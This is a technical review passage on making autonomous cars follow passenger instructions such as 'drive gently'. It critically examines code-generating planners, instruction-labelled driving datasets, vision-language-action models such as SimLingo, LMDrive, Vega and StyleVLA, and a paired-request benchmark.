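People can read a generated program, which is an advantage over a neural network that turns images and words directly into a path. *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a program's logic "observable and interpretable", and Cui and colleagues make a similar point about the reasoning that accompanies the code.

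This is true, but it helps the passenger little. Most passengers can't read Python, and even a programmer would need more than the second or two before the car acts. A reader would also need the function's documentation to judge the overtaking program, because the program's text doesn't show whether a negative distance means that the other car is ahead. If the sign were reversed, the second loop would end at once and the car would never speed up to pass.

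Reading the program is more useful to engineers afterwards. They can find the 5-metre rule that let a car set off towards a stationary vehicle, for example, and correct the number. Reading a reward function helps less. It shows what earns points, but a neural network does the driving and may earn those points in a way nobody intended.

LaMPilot restricts the program to approved functions, and Ma and colleagues describe the control functions as a fail-safe with hard safety constraints. Supporters of generated code can therefore argue that safety need not depend on someone reading the program. But the car still crashed in up to 4.1% of tests, so the constraints did not cover every dangerous combination of permitted calls. The restriction to approved functions is also loose, because LaMPilot runs programs with Python's `exec` command, which by default leaves Python's built-in functions available,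 including the one that opens files. A real car would need to run the program in proper isolation.

Automatic checks can reject some bad programs before they are used. The system in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which generates programs for simulated social dilemmas, examines each program's structure and runs it briefly. If the program fails, the language model tries again. For driving, such a check should also look for loops without a `yield`, since these never return control and never produce the error that would trigger the autopilot. In robotics, *OVITA* (2025) extracts the key numbers from generated code. In the overtaking program, this method would identify the factor of 1.5, and a simple range check could reject 168 km/h.

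These checks find broken programs and extreme numbers, but a program that lowers the speed by 30% for a passenger who wanted softer braking would pass them all. Simulation is a better test of whether a program fits the request, because it shows what the car would do. In *ADRD* (2025), one language model plans driving tactics, another writes them as Python functions, and a third suggests corrections after the functions have run in a simulator. In *COvolve* (2026), a model improves a CARLA driving program one structural change at a time, with instructions that the program should avoid jerky driving and stop safely if the input is invalid. Both methods take repeated attempts, so they are better suited to preparing a library of tested programs than to answering a waiting passenger.

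A simulation also needs a criterion for success. If the language model that wrote the program also writes the criterion, both can contain the same mistake. For example, a model that interprets "gently" as "slowly" can write a program that drives slowly and a criterion that checks that the car drove slowly. Engineers can supply fixed limits on speed, braking and jerk that don't depend on the model's interpretation, but meeting them only shows that the ride is acceptable, and the passenger may have asked for something more specific.

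Cui and colleagues consider even GPT-4's 0.9% collision rate in their own tests unacceptable on a real road. They argue that language models should not directly control safety-critical functions, which is a main reason the model on their real cars only adjusts settings.

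## Datasets that pair instructions with driving

A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and words directly into a path, has to learn from examples how the word "gently" should affect the driving. A complete example has a scene (camera images and the car's recent motion), an instruction, and a drive that follows it. Ordinary driving recordings contain no instructions. Talk2Car has scenes and commands, but nobody drove the car in response to the commands.

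In these datasets, the driving has to depend on the instruction. If the car in a recording stops at a red light and the instruction is "stop at the light", the model can predict the stop from the image alone and learn to ignore the instruction.

Instructions can also be about either where to go or how to drive. A map is usually enough to check whether a car obeyed "turn left after the bus stop", but not whether it obeyed "take it easy", because two cars can follow the same route while only one drives the way the passenger wanted. A model can be trained on thousands of turning instructions without any example in which "gently" changes the braking.

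### doScenes and the taxi test

*doScenes* (Roy, Perisetla and colleagues, 2024) adds instructions to nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short street recordings from Boston and Singapore. Annotators watched each clip and applied what the researchers call the taxi test, asking what they would have to tell a taxi driver to make the car move as it does in the video. They could write several instructions for one clip, and they left the instruction blank if the car was only waiting at a red light or following its lane.

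They also tagged each instruction by the kind of object it mentions. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, a later paper from the same group, counts 3,924 annotations:

| Objects mentioned | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | "Go straight" |
| Fixed | 23.5% | "Stop at the blue sign" |
| Moving | 11.1% | "Follow the white van" |
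| Both | 6.8% | "Merge right after the silver van passes, then stop before the crosswalk" |

The shares add to 105.6%, or to 92% if the second and third rows include the fourth, so they are only a rough guide. Just 1,423 annotations (36%) contain a request for a recognisable change in the car's motion. The rest are blank or describe what the car would have done anyway.

Roy and colleagues state that their instructions cover where the car should move but not necessarily how, and that a model trained on them may not respond to requests about speed or style. They attribute this to writing the instructions after the drive. The taxi test makes the problem worse, because it calls for an instruction only when the car departs from default driving. Braking softly for a queue looks like default driving to an annotator, who watches a video and can't feel how hard the car brakes.

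### Adding the instructions to OpenEMMA

In February 2026, *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* reported tests of OpenEMMA with these instructions. OpenEMMA prompts a vision-language model (here LLaVA-1.6, with 7 billion parameters) to describe the scene, identify important road users and state the car's intention, and then to predict ten steps of speed and curvature. The researchers added each instruction to the prompt as the passenger's words and told the model to prioritise it unless it was unsafe. They did not train the model on the instructions.

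They ran 849 scenes with and without instructions and measured the average distance between the predicted positions and the recorded ones. When a scene had several instructions, they calculated the error for each wording. The paper gives no unit, but the figures are presumably in metres:

| | No instruction | Best wording | Average wording | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 6,201 | 10.0 | 78.5 | 151 |
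| Without about 20 outliers | 2.88 | 2.73 | 2.93 | 3.11 |

The first row gives the paper's headline result, a 98.7% reduction in error. The reduction comes almost entirely from the outliers, where the model without instructions must have been wrong by about 250 kilometres on average. In many of these scenes the car had to stand still for a long time, and an instruction to wait for the green light helped. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) treats preventing these rare, severe failures as the main benefit. This does help OpenEMMA, but a simple check that rejects physically impossible paths would probably have caught the same errors.

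In the remaining scenes, the average instruction made the prediction 1.7% worse. The best wording improved it by 5.1%, but identifying that wording required comparing every result with the recorded path, which a passenger doesn't have. Choosing the lowest of several errors would produce some improvement even if the wording had only random effects.

The effect varied with the length and content of the instruction (outliers again removed):

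| Instruction | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 words | 3.00 | 3.32 |
| 5–8 words | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| 9–12 words | 2.92 | 2.89 |
| 13–18 words | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| 19 words or more | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Mentions no object | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| Mentions fixed objects only | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Mentions moving objects only | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| Mentions both | 2.83 | 2.78 |

Very short instructions and those that mention no object clearly worsened results, while other instructions improved them by at most about 2%. "Drive more gently" has three words and mentions no object, so it belongs to both harmful groups. This is only weak evidence that such a request would do harm, because the instructions tested were mostly about where to go.

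The longer instructions may also have had an unfair advantage. One annotator wrote "Turn left, then slow down and turn slightly right to avoid road obstruction", which gives the model much of the recorded path it is supposed to predict. The annotator could write this only because the drive was over.

Individual scenes show that an instruction can change the model's prediction. In one, the model predicted a left turn into oncoming traffic until it was given the instruction "Go straight when the stoplight turns green". But a prediction closer to the recorded path doesn't prove that the model understood the instruction, a limitation noted in the paper.

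### Inferring style from recorded motion

Researchers can build datasets of driving styles by starting from recorded motion. In *StyleDrive* (2025), Hao, Jing and colleagues labelled nearly 30,000 real clips from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. They first used maps to sort the clips into eleven types of situation, such as lane changes and roundabouts. They then used a vision-language model, which they had trained further on driving questions, to look for details such as a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian.

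Each clip received two provisional labels. One came from rules for that type of situation, based on speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles. The other came from the vision-language model, which judged, for example, whether the car was merging assertively or yielding. The final label was "aggressive" if either provisional label was, "conservative" only if both were, and "normal" otherwise. The researchers combined the labels this way because the vision-language model tended to confuse conservative with normal driving. People then reviewed borderline clips.

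The results vary greatly with the situation. Hao and colleagues classed 10.8% of lane-following clips as aggressive, compared with 32.4% of lane changes and 37.3% of clips on internal roads, such as those around hotels and hospitals. They classed all clips in car parks as normal. Some of the rules reflect circumstances more than preferences. At a crosswalk, an average speed below 2 m/s counts as conservative, so even an impatient driver who stops for a pedestrian would meet the rule.

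In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked StyleDrive's labels against the human driving recorded in its test scenes. The labels accounted for 0.6% of the variation in peak acceleration and 1.2% in peak braking, while grouping the clips by speed accounted for 38 to 40% of the variation in each. In 77.5% of the "conservative" clips, the car was moving at less than 2 m/s.

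StyleDrive's rules differ between situations, so pooling all the clips could hide real differences. Zheng and colleagues therefore accounted for the type of situation, turns, the vehicle ahead and the road. The labels then explained a further 3.7% of the variation in how harshly people drove, and none of the variation in how close they came to others. Zheng and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but their figures are a serious problem for anyone who wants to teach a model gentle driving from these clips, because the model would mainly learn that a conservative car is nearly stationary.

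Hao and colleagues cite the performance of trained models as evidence for their labels. On a driving test adapted to account for driving style, the model DiffusionDrive scored 79.3 without labels and 84.1 with them. But when the researchers gave the trained model the same label for every scene, it still scored between 83.0 and 83.9, so most of the gain did not depend on the right label.

### Machine-written instructions and simulated alternatives

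Language models can write instructions for recorded drives much faster than people can. *Tiresias* (2026) gives a model a sequence of images, a map of the car's path and a summary of its speed, and prompts it to write three navigation instructions in different styles. The instructions must include changes of speed, and all three must mention the stop if the car stood still for several frames. *Vega* (2026) introduces InstructScene, a dataset of about 100,000 scenes and instructions.

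Such instructions can describe speed in more detail than those in doScenes because the model receives measurements. But its input also shows how the drive ended, so an instruction such as "Slow down and stop" may describe the recording accurately even if no passenger would have needed to say it.

A simulator can provide several drives through the same situation, which no road recording contains. In *StyleVLA*, Gao, Hua and colleagues (2026) ran an optimising planner on each traffic scene with five sets of cost weights. They paired each path with a command built from a template, such as "Plan a trajectory with [Mode] driving style". Different weights often produced the same driving in dense traffic, so they filtered the samples and kept 76,030 from 1,216 scenarios.

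Their "comfort" weights penalise jerk more than three times as heavily as the "sporty" weights do (0.80 against 0.25). These are the averages for the paths they kept:

| Style | Speed (m/s) | Typical acceleration (m/s²) | Typical jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 7.21 | 0.585 | 0.727 |
| Balanced | 7.15 | 0.588 | 0.750 |
| Sporty | 7.32 | 0.558 | 0.780 |
| Safety | 6.39 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
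| Default | 6.80 | 0.486 | 0.794 |

On average, the comfort paths have slightly more acceleration than the sporty ones. Their jerk is lower by 0.05 m/s³, about a tenth of the smallest difference that people noticed in the experiment cited earlier. Individual pairs of paths may differ more, but this data gives a model trained on it only weak evidence of what "comfort" means.

The filter probably didn't help much. It keeps a path if its speed, acceleration and jerk are typical of the style that produced it, but doesn't check whether they are equally typical of another style. When two styles have almost the same average, their most typical paths are the hardest to tell apart.

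*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) provides much more distinct alternatives. It simulates each of 606 situations thirteen times, for 7,878 runs in all. In one run the car continues normally, and in the other twelve it spends 2.5 seconds accelerating, braking, steering left or steering right, each at three strengths. The dataset contains no passenger requests, and its brief interventions are not whole driving styles, but someone could add a request such as "brake more softly" and find a matching run. Each run replays the route from the beginning, so the traffic before the intervention is closely matched across runs but not guaranteed to be identical.

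### Asking people to drive in a given manner

Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDrive*, argue that labels inferred from recordings and rewards chosen by language models are both guesses about style. They instead told 15 licensed drivers how to drive. Each participant drove their own set of simulated routes three times, once under each of three instructions, in random order. The conservative instruction was to yield whenever possible and keep to 16–24 km/h on ordinary streets. The neutral instruction was to obey traffic law at a reasonable speed. The aggressive instruction was to drive as fast as they could without crashing, to tailgate and to cut off merging vehicles.

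The researchers supervised the drives and afterwards compared the average speeds across the 55 routes, which were 16, 21 and 28 km/h. Because the driver and the route stayed the same, the instruction explains these differences much better than it could in StyleDrive. But the conservative instruction included a speed, so the comparison partly shows that participants could keep to a stated speed. The researchers didn't ask for gentle driving in any of the three instructions. The participants sat in a racing seat in front of three screens, so they probably couldn't feel their own braking.

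Other projects record people driving in their usual way. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people fill in a questionnaire and drive through 20 simulated scenarios. They also prepared nine instructions for each scenario, covering three styles at three levels of directness. The participants did not drive in response to these instructions. A language model converted each instruction into values for safety, efficiency and comfort, which then guided the training.

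*DriveDNA* (2026) labels 975 hours of real driving with the driver's identity instead of style words, covering 465 drivers and 115 vehicle models. Nobody has to judge whether a driver is aggressive, but the label alone can't connect a person's driving to a word such as "gently". A driver may also seem gentle only because they live near quiet roads. To address this, *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) has the same people repeat identical simulated routes, which separates lasting habits from chance.

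### What a label written afterwards can't show

An annotator might watch a recording of a driver braking softly for a red light and write "brake gently". The label fits the drive, but the recording doesn't show what the driver would have done if a passenger had said "hurry up". The driver may always brake softly, or the light may have been red for so long that anyone would have braked softly.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, express the problem as a formula. *A* is the recorded driving, *S* the situation beforehand and *L′* a label written afterwards:

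*P*(*A* | do(*L′* = *ℓ*), *S*) = *P*(*A* | *S*)

The term do(*L′* = *ℓ*) means that someone sets the label to *ℓ*, whatever happened on the road. The two probabilities are equal because rewriting a label can't change a drive that is already over. The label may still predict the driving very well, since the person who wrote it watched the drive. doScenes takes its name from this notation because its instructions are meant to imitate commands that would have caused the driving. Roy and colleagues concede that the instructions are "only a proxy for a true signal".

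The formula applies to the recorded driver, not to a model trained on the recordings. Such a model may well learn to respond to new instructions, and robotics researchers have trained useful systems on goals they assigned after the robots had acted. But the model may instead learn to predict the driving from the scene and make little use of the instruction.

Recording spoken instructions during drives removes part of the problem. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer collected 28 real drives in which a passenger gave 135 spoken directions, and logged the directions Google Maps would have given at the same time. For the 87 turns that both announced, the app's directions included the road name 93% of the time and the passenger's 1%. The passenger used words such as "here" or "now" for 44% of these turns, and the app for 1%. Instructions modelled on navigation apps are evidently a poor substitute for passengers'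 speech, although the recordings cover only one passenger in one city. Four people also wrote instructions for the recordings afterwards, but the researchers have not yet compared these with what the passenger said.

Even an instruction spoken in advance may not cause what follows. A driver who knows that the passenger is late may already intend to hurry before hearing "faster, please". Ruling this out requires varying the request independently of the situation. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer did this for directions by having a computer pick one of the permitted turns at random and announce it to the driver for 321 junction crossings.

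The same method would work for driving style. Before each stretch of road, a computer could randomly request gentle driving, request brisk driving or give no instruction, and sensors could then record acceleration and jerk. Srewa and colleagues came closest to this by giving their three instructions in random order, but they used only a simulator and checked only speed.

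## Models that turn images and words directly into a path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) predicts the path directly, without a style table or a list of weights. The learned meaning of "gently" is spread across the network's parameters, often billions of them. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* divides a typical driving VLA into an encoder for the sensor data, a language model that combines this data with the words, and a decoder that outputs a path or direct commands for steering, accelerator and brakes.

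### From pixels and words to waypoints

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, describe a small VLA, with about a billion parameters, that drives in the CARLA simulator using only camera images. It works in six steps:

1. An image encoder splits the camera picture into two tiles and turns each into 256 tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format that the language model uses for words.
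2. A program places these in a prompt with the car's speed, the next points on the route (or a command such as "turn left") and an instruction.
3. The language model processes all the tokens together, so the tokens for "slow down" can draw on those that represent a vehicle ahead.
4. The model writes a short comment on what the car should do and why.
5. The model then processes a set of extra tokens reserved for driving, and a small network converts the results into two series of points. The path points are one metre apart. The speed points give the car's position every quarter of a second.
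6. Two controllers convert these points into steering and acceleration.

The word "gently" could affect the ride through the spacing of the speed points. If the car holds 10 m/s, these points are 2.5 metres apart. If it brakes at 3 m/s², each gap is 19 centimetres shorter than the one before. To halve the braking to 1.5 m/s², the word would only have to reduce that difference to 9 centimetres.

Jerk depends on even smaller differences. Suppose the predicted positions swing 2.5 centimetres ahead of and behind a smooth path once a second. If the car follows them exactly, its acceleration swings between about +1 and −1 m/s² and its jerk peaks at about 6 m/s³. The passenger would find this ride very rough, but the swings would hardly change the average distance from the correct path, which some tests use as their measure.

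The controllers can also make the ride rough when the model predicts a gentle path, because they don't receive the passenger's instruction. SimLingo's speed controller receives a target speed derived from the speed points and works out the acceleration itself. Renz and colleagues' results for an older driving model without language show that the controller can affect comfort considerably. When they retuned it, the share of routes the model completed without an infraction rose from 19% to 38%, but its comfort score fell from 51.6 to 30.8.

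### When a model can ignore the words

Most VLAs learn by imitation. The network predicts a path, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error between that path and the recorded one. The network learns to use the words only if they help reduce this error.

Two recordings might show a car approaching the same red light, braking at 1 m/s² in the one labelled "stop gently" and at 3 m/s² in the one labelled "stop briskly". A network that ignores the labels can do no better than predict 2 m/s² for both, which is wrong by 1 m/s² each time, while one that uses them can be exactly right. But if the car brakes at 2 m/s² in both recordings, a network can be exactly right without using the labels.

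Renz and colleagues attribute this problem to instructions written after the drives were recorded. The problem is less serious for instructions about the route than for those about the manner of driving. A picture of a junction doesn't show which exit the driver will take, so "turn left" helps the model predict the path even if it was written afterwards. But if the recorded driver always brakes the same way for a red light, the model can predict the braking from the picture, and "gently" adds no information.

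### LMDrive: instructions that choose the route

*LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained an early VLA to follow instructions in a closed loop. The researchers recorded about 3 million frames of a rule-based program driving in CARLA with full knowledge of the simulated world. They cut the recordings into 64,000 clips of 2 to 20 seconds and paired each with a navigation instruction, such as "Hang a left at the next crossroads". They also added 464,000 warnings, such as "Watch for walkers up front", and had ChatGPT write eight wordings for each type of instruction.

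LMDrive combines images from four cameras with data from a laser scanner. Its 7-billion-parameter language model stayed fixed, and the main training stage adjusted only the small networks connecting it to the sensors and the output. Training penalised both the distance between predicted and recorded waypoints and mistakes in judging whether the car had completed the instruction. The second penalty teaches the model when a command such as "turn left at the next junction" no longer applies.

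The tests gave route information only in words, so a model that ignored them would soon have left the route. The best version covered 77.9% of the distance on routes shorter than 150 metres and 46.5% on routes longer than 500 metres. A version whose language model started from random values covered only 24.7% and 16.2%, so learning from text evidently helps the model drive.

Giving the model the warnings during the test also cut collisions with vehicles from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre and roughly halved the number of red lights it ran. But a warning about a pedestrian is information about the scene, and the car should slow down for the pedestrian whatever style the passenger prefers.

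Training on warnings changed the driving even in a test without them. A model trained with some warnings covered less distance than one trained with none (60.0% against 67.1%) but scored much better on avoiding infractions (0.84 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect). Words in the training data can therefore make a car more cautious in general without giving the passenger any control over how cautious it is.

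Only the commands to slow down and to stop, among LMDrive's 56 instruction types, come close to specifying a driving style. The same rule-based program drove the car in every training clip, so the model had only one style to learn from. Shao and colleagues scored the model on distance covered, collisions and traffic violations, but not on acceleration, jerk or headway.

### SimLingo: several correct answers for one scene

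Renz and colleagues tackled the problem by changing the training data. Their method, Action Dreaming, takes one moment from a recorded simulator drive and calculates several possible futures for the car. The other road users keep to their recorded paths, and a simplified model of the vehicle predicts where each set of controls would take the car. The same image can then appear in training with "slow down", "speed up", a target speed, a lane change, or an instruction to drive towards a traffic cone, so the model has to use the words to work out which path is correct.

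Half of the training examples came from ordinary expert driving and half from Action Dreaming. The training error combined the distance from the correct points with mistakes in the model's written answers. Some of the imagined drives end in a crash, so the researchers tested the predicted paths in an open loop, without driving them. The table in *SimLingo* gives the share of instructions that the model followed:

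| Instruction | Without Action Dreaming data | With Action Dreaming data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 56.5% | 92.5% |
| Slow down | 22.6% | 84.9% |
| Reach a target speed | 19.4% | 86.8% |
| Change lane | 3.2% | 83.0% |
| Drive towards an object | 21.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 24.5% | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives different averages, 28.2% and 73.0%. The tests may also have been small. The percentages in the first column could come from as few as 62 examples per instruction type, and those in the second from as few as 53. If those were the actual numbers, the two models were tested on different sets. Even so, the improvement is far too large to be chance. Training on several instructions for one scene makes the predicted path depend on the words.

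However, the test can't show whether the model drives gently. For "slow down", a program fits a straight line to the predicted speeds, and the line must fall by more than 5% of the current speed. The rule doesn't specify a time unit. If it means 5% per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s has to brake at more than 1.5 m/s² to pass the test, which exceeds the roughly 1.1 m/s² that people in the motion-simulator experiment found acceptable. If it means 5% per waypoint, the car has to brake four times as hard. Under either reading, a soft reduction in speed might fail, and an emergency stop would pass because the rule has no upper limit.

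The training examples have the same bias. The program created the "slower" drives by releasing the accelerator and applying the brake, and the "faster" ones by setting the acceleration to a random value above 50% of the maximum. A model trained this way will probably brake when a passenger says "slower", even where easing off the accelerator would be enough. Action Dreaming could teach "gently" if someone generated labelled examples of soft and hard braking for the same scene, but Renz and colleagues did not include such a pair.

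*SimLingo* measured comfort only in ordinary closed-loop driving, without requests about style. The model's comfort score was 33.7, lower than that of several older models, which the paper attributes to its higher speed. The score uses loose limits, allowing braking of up to 4.05 m/s² and jerk along the road of up to 4.13 m/s³. The paper did not measure headway. SimLingo's success with imagined drives carries over poorly to closed-loop requests. In *Language2Drive*, which paired opposite instructions for the same scene, SimLingo carried out both instructions in about 1% of CARLA pairs, and LMDrive did so in none.

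*Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a reverse task to this kind of training. The model predicts the drive from the instruction, and it also has to work out the instruction from the image and the drive. The total training error is

error in the predicted drive + λ × error in the recovered instruction

where λ sets how much the reverse task counts. The idea is that a model which can name the instruction behind a drive has learned a closer connection between the two. This can work only if different instructions led to visibly different drives. If the "gentle" and "ordinary" examples are nearly identical, nothing in the motion tells the model which word to recover.

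### Vega: predicting the next image as well as the path

*Vega* proposes a different remedy, which is to have the model predict what the camera will see as well as where the car will go. The paper argues that a path of a few numbers gives the network too little to learn from, and that a whole image gives it much more.

Its dataset, InstructScene, has 85,109 training scenes and 12,144 test scenes, all from recorded drives. A vision-language model with 72 billion parameters received four frames up to a given moment and ten from the next five seconds. It described what the car did, then wrote an instruction that would lead to this behaviour. Because such models are poor at judging the car's own motion, a program added hints based on thresholds for speed, acceleration and rate of turning. Each scene has one recorded drive and an instruction derived from it, which allows a model to ignore the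 words.

During training, a program adds random noise to the recorded path and to the future image, and the network learns to estimate the noise. Errors in the path and the image count equally. When the trained model drives, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step until a path remains. It can then generate an image of the scene that would result.

The image task improved driving on NAVSIM, a test based on recorded scenes that combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures into one score. In a comparison of training methods, adding future images raised the score from 51.8 to 77.9. The final model scored 87.9, and the human drivers scored 94.8. A simpler VLA trained on the same instructions scored about 60 and often failed to follow them.

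It is less clear that predicting images teaches the model to match its path to the instruction. In training, the part of the network that generates the image receives the recorded path as well as the instruction. The path already shows where the camera will be, so the network can learn much about the consequences of driving without learning what the instruction means. The test instructions also came from recordings of what happened next. If Vega received them during scoring, it had some information about the human driver's path that the competing models lacked.

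The researchers show selected scenes in which Vega speeds up, slows down or holds its speed as instructed, but they did not score how well it follows instructions. The scenes are encouraging, but readers can't judge from them how often Vega fails. Vega scored 100 for comfort, but every model in the comparison scored at least 99.8, so the score can't be used to distinguish a gentle ride from an ordinary one. The researchers did not compare acceleration, jerk or headway under different instructions.

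Vega does have a way to strengthen the influence of words, called classifier-free guidance. In training, the program sometimes leaves out the instruction, so the model learns to predict with and without it. When the model drives, the program combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without words + *w* × (prediction with words − prediction without words)

The model applies this to its noise estimates, but braking is a simpler example. If the model would brake at 2.0 m/s² without the request and at 1.8 m/s² with "gently", setting *w* to 3 gives 1.4 m/s². *MindVLA-U1* (2026) uses a version of this technique to make a stated intent change the path by a measurable amount.

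The same value of *w* can soften the braking a lot in one scene and hardly at all in another, so *w* is not a comfort setting. If the model has learned nothing from "gently", the difference is zero and *w* has no effect. If it has learned that "gently" means "slowly", a higher *w* makes the car drive even more slowly.

### StyleVLA: named styles and a check on the physics

Of these four models, only StyleVLA was trained on commands that name driving styles. Gao and colleagues created its training paths with the five sets of planner weights described earlier and paired the paths with views from above. They also replayed scenes in CARLA to get 42,084 examples with front-camera images. The prompt contains the style command, the car's last half second of motion and a goal. The 4-billion-parameter model then writes the car's position, speed, acceleration and heading as text, at half-second intervals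 for the next three seconds.

The training error has three parts. The first counts wrong tokens in the text, as in ordinary language-model training. For the second, a small extra network converts the model's internal values into numbers, and a program measures how far these are from the correct path. The third checks whether the numbers are consistent with one another. On a straight road, the distance the car covers in a time Δ*t* should be

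speed × Δ*t* + ½ × acceleration × Δ*t*²

A car that is travelling at 8 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² should cover 3.75 metres in the next half second, so a prediction of 5 metres adds to the error. This check discourages impossible paths but does not measure comfort, so braking at 8 m/s² also passes if the predicted distance is 3 metres.

Gao and colleagues tested the model on scenes held back from training and compared it with Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model:

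| Model and view | Average error (m) | Paths with an average error below 1 m | Time per path (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleVLA, from above | 1.15 | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| StyleVLA, front camera | 1.17 | 38.6% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, from above | 1.72 | 16.4% | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, front camera | 1.54 | 17.7% | 91.4 |

StyleVLA was much faster and more accurate than Gemini. But Gemini had no training on these paths and little basis for predicting what Gao and colleagues' planner does when set to "comfort", so its lower score doesn't mean that it is worse at interpreting comfort. StyleVLA is only just fast enough, since it takes about two seconds to produce a path that covers three seconds of driving.

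The physics check contributed little to the result. In a test with a larger model, adding the second part of the training error raised the share of paths that were off by less than 1 metre from 29.0% to 32.1%, and adding the physics check raised it to 33.2%. With the front camera, StyleVLA's numbers were less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro's, with a typical mismatch of 11 centimetres compared with 6.

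Gao and colleagues say that their overall score, 0.55 with the view from above and 0.51 with the front camera, includes adherence to the requested style, but its formula has no term for style. It measures how closely the model's path matches the one the planner produced under that style, and how accurate the speed and heading are. In the training data, comfort paths average 24.5 metres and sporty ones 25.1 metres. This 60-centimetre difference is smaller than the model's average error, so a model that ignored the style command could often score about as well as one that followed it. The researchers do not report a run with the command removed or swapped, which would have tested this.

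The researchers tested StyleVLA with style commands but did not test whether those commands changed the ride. The model outputs an acceleration for every half second, so they could easily have compared its driving under different commands. They report acceleration and jerk for the training paths but not for the model's predictions, and they did not measure headway.

### What the direct approach gains and gives up

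The main advantage of a VLA is that it can interpret the words and the scene together. Just before a junction, SimLingo responded to an instruction to turn left by predicting a left turn. On a multi-lane road far from any junction, it responded to the same instruction by moving into the left lane. This could be just as useful for driving style, because braking softly for a queue depends on detecting the queue early. A VLA could also respond to "give that cyclist more room" even if no engineer had created a setting for cyclists. But so far, the evidence for this flexibility comes from manoeuvres and simple changes of speed.

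A VLA still relies on some hand-made settings, but they are in its training data instead of the planner. Engineers chose the weights that define "comfort" in StyleVLA's training data, the brake command that defines "slower" in Action Dreaming, and the speed thresholds behind some of InstructScene's wording. If "slower" turns out to mean braking too hard, engineers have to produce new examples and retrain the model instead of correcting one number.

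Models that learn from people's driving, such as Drive My Way, can avoid some of these definitions. But they depend on the recorded drivers having varied their driving in the way the words describe, and the datasets seldom show whether they did.

The harder problem is that nobody can inspect the network to find out how it will interpret "gently", or set limits on that beforehand. An engineer can look up the braking limit in an optimising planner and see that it is 1.0 m/s², but has to run a VLA in many scenes, with many wordings, and measure how it drives. Good results in those scenes don't guarantee good results in a new one, and retraining can change all of them. SimLingo's written comments offer some insight, but Renz and colleagues themselves warn that a model's text output can contradict its driving. For example, the text may mention a red light while the car accelerates.

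The weights for the dizzy passenger were easy to read and looked sensible, but the simulated ride was no smoother. Engineers therefore have to measure the car's motion to find out whether the ride became gentler, whether they use readable settings or a VLA. A planner's limits at least restrict how wrong the result can be, while a VLA has no such limits unless engineers add them outside the network.

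Engineers could cap the acceleration of every path before it reaches the controller. This would keep a misunderstood request from producing violent braking, although the cap would need exceptions for emergencies. The cap would not make the model respond to "gently". If the ordinary ride already stays below the cap, a passenger could ask for a gentler one and feel no difference.

Recent work on VLAs still focuses mostly on where the car should go. *SafeDriveVLA* (October 2026) trains a model to follow safe navigation signals and to recognise those that conflict with the scene. This is easier to check than gentleness, because a map and the positions of other road users show whether a turn is possible. To check "gently", researchers would first have to decide which accelerations, jerks and following distances count as correct, a decision the direct approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

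## Testing whether the instruction changes the driving

Suppose a researcher asks a car to turn left at a junction where it could equally well go straight, and it turns left without hitting anything. The car has driven well and completed the request, but if it turns left at every such junction, whatever anyone says, the instruction had no effect. To find out whether the instruction mattered, the researcher has to put the car back at the same junction and ask it to go straight.

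The car that always goes left drives well and completes a request to go left, but it can't complete a request to go right in the same scene. A passenger can choose how the car drives only if it can follow whichever of the two requests they make. *Language2Drive*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests for this ability directly.

### One scene, two opposite requests

The benchmark consists of pairs of runs that start with the same map, traffic, camera history and random seed and differ only in the request. Both requests are feasible, but no single drive can satisfy both. The tests are closed-loop, so the two runs develop separately after the start. Only the scoring program receives the destination and the correct path, so the model has to rely on the words of the request.

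The program checks the car's motion against written criteria. A run succeeds only if it meets the criterion for its request, fails the criterion for the opposite request, and passes checks on safety, progress, timing and stability. For "Park in space B204", the default rules require the car to be inside that space, pointing within 15 degrees of the right direction, and nearly stationary for three seconds. For a speed request, the car must drive the whole marked stretch at the requested speed, so it can't pass by stopping beforehand.

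There are four kinds of instruction:

| Kind | What the words control | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | One manoeuvre or setting | "Turn left at this intersection." / "Go straight through this intersection." |
| Lasting behaviour | Speed, lane or position relative to another vehicle over a stretch of road | "Safely pass the slow truck." / "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck." |
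| Named place | Which road, area or parking space to use | "Park in space B204." / "Park in space B205." |
| Longer program | Order, conditions, or a place to remember | "First visit B208, then go to F206." / the same in reverse order |

The main part has 64 pairs in the CARLA simulator, 16 of each kind. Each request comes in three wordings, which makes 384 runs per model. Another 30 pairs use 23 scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads. These pairs cover only single actions and lasting behaviour, with one wording per request.

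### Single and paired success

For each pair, let *s*₁ be 1 if the first run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *s*₂ be the same for the second run. The two main scores are:

single success = 100 × average of (*s*₁ + *s*₂) ÷ 2

paired success = 100 × average of *s*₁ × *s*₂

The program averages over the wordings of each pair and then over all pairs. For a car that always turns left, *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₂ is 0 every time. Its single success is 100 × (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50, and its paired success is 100 × 1 × 0 = 0.

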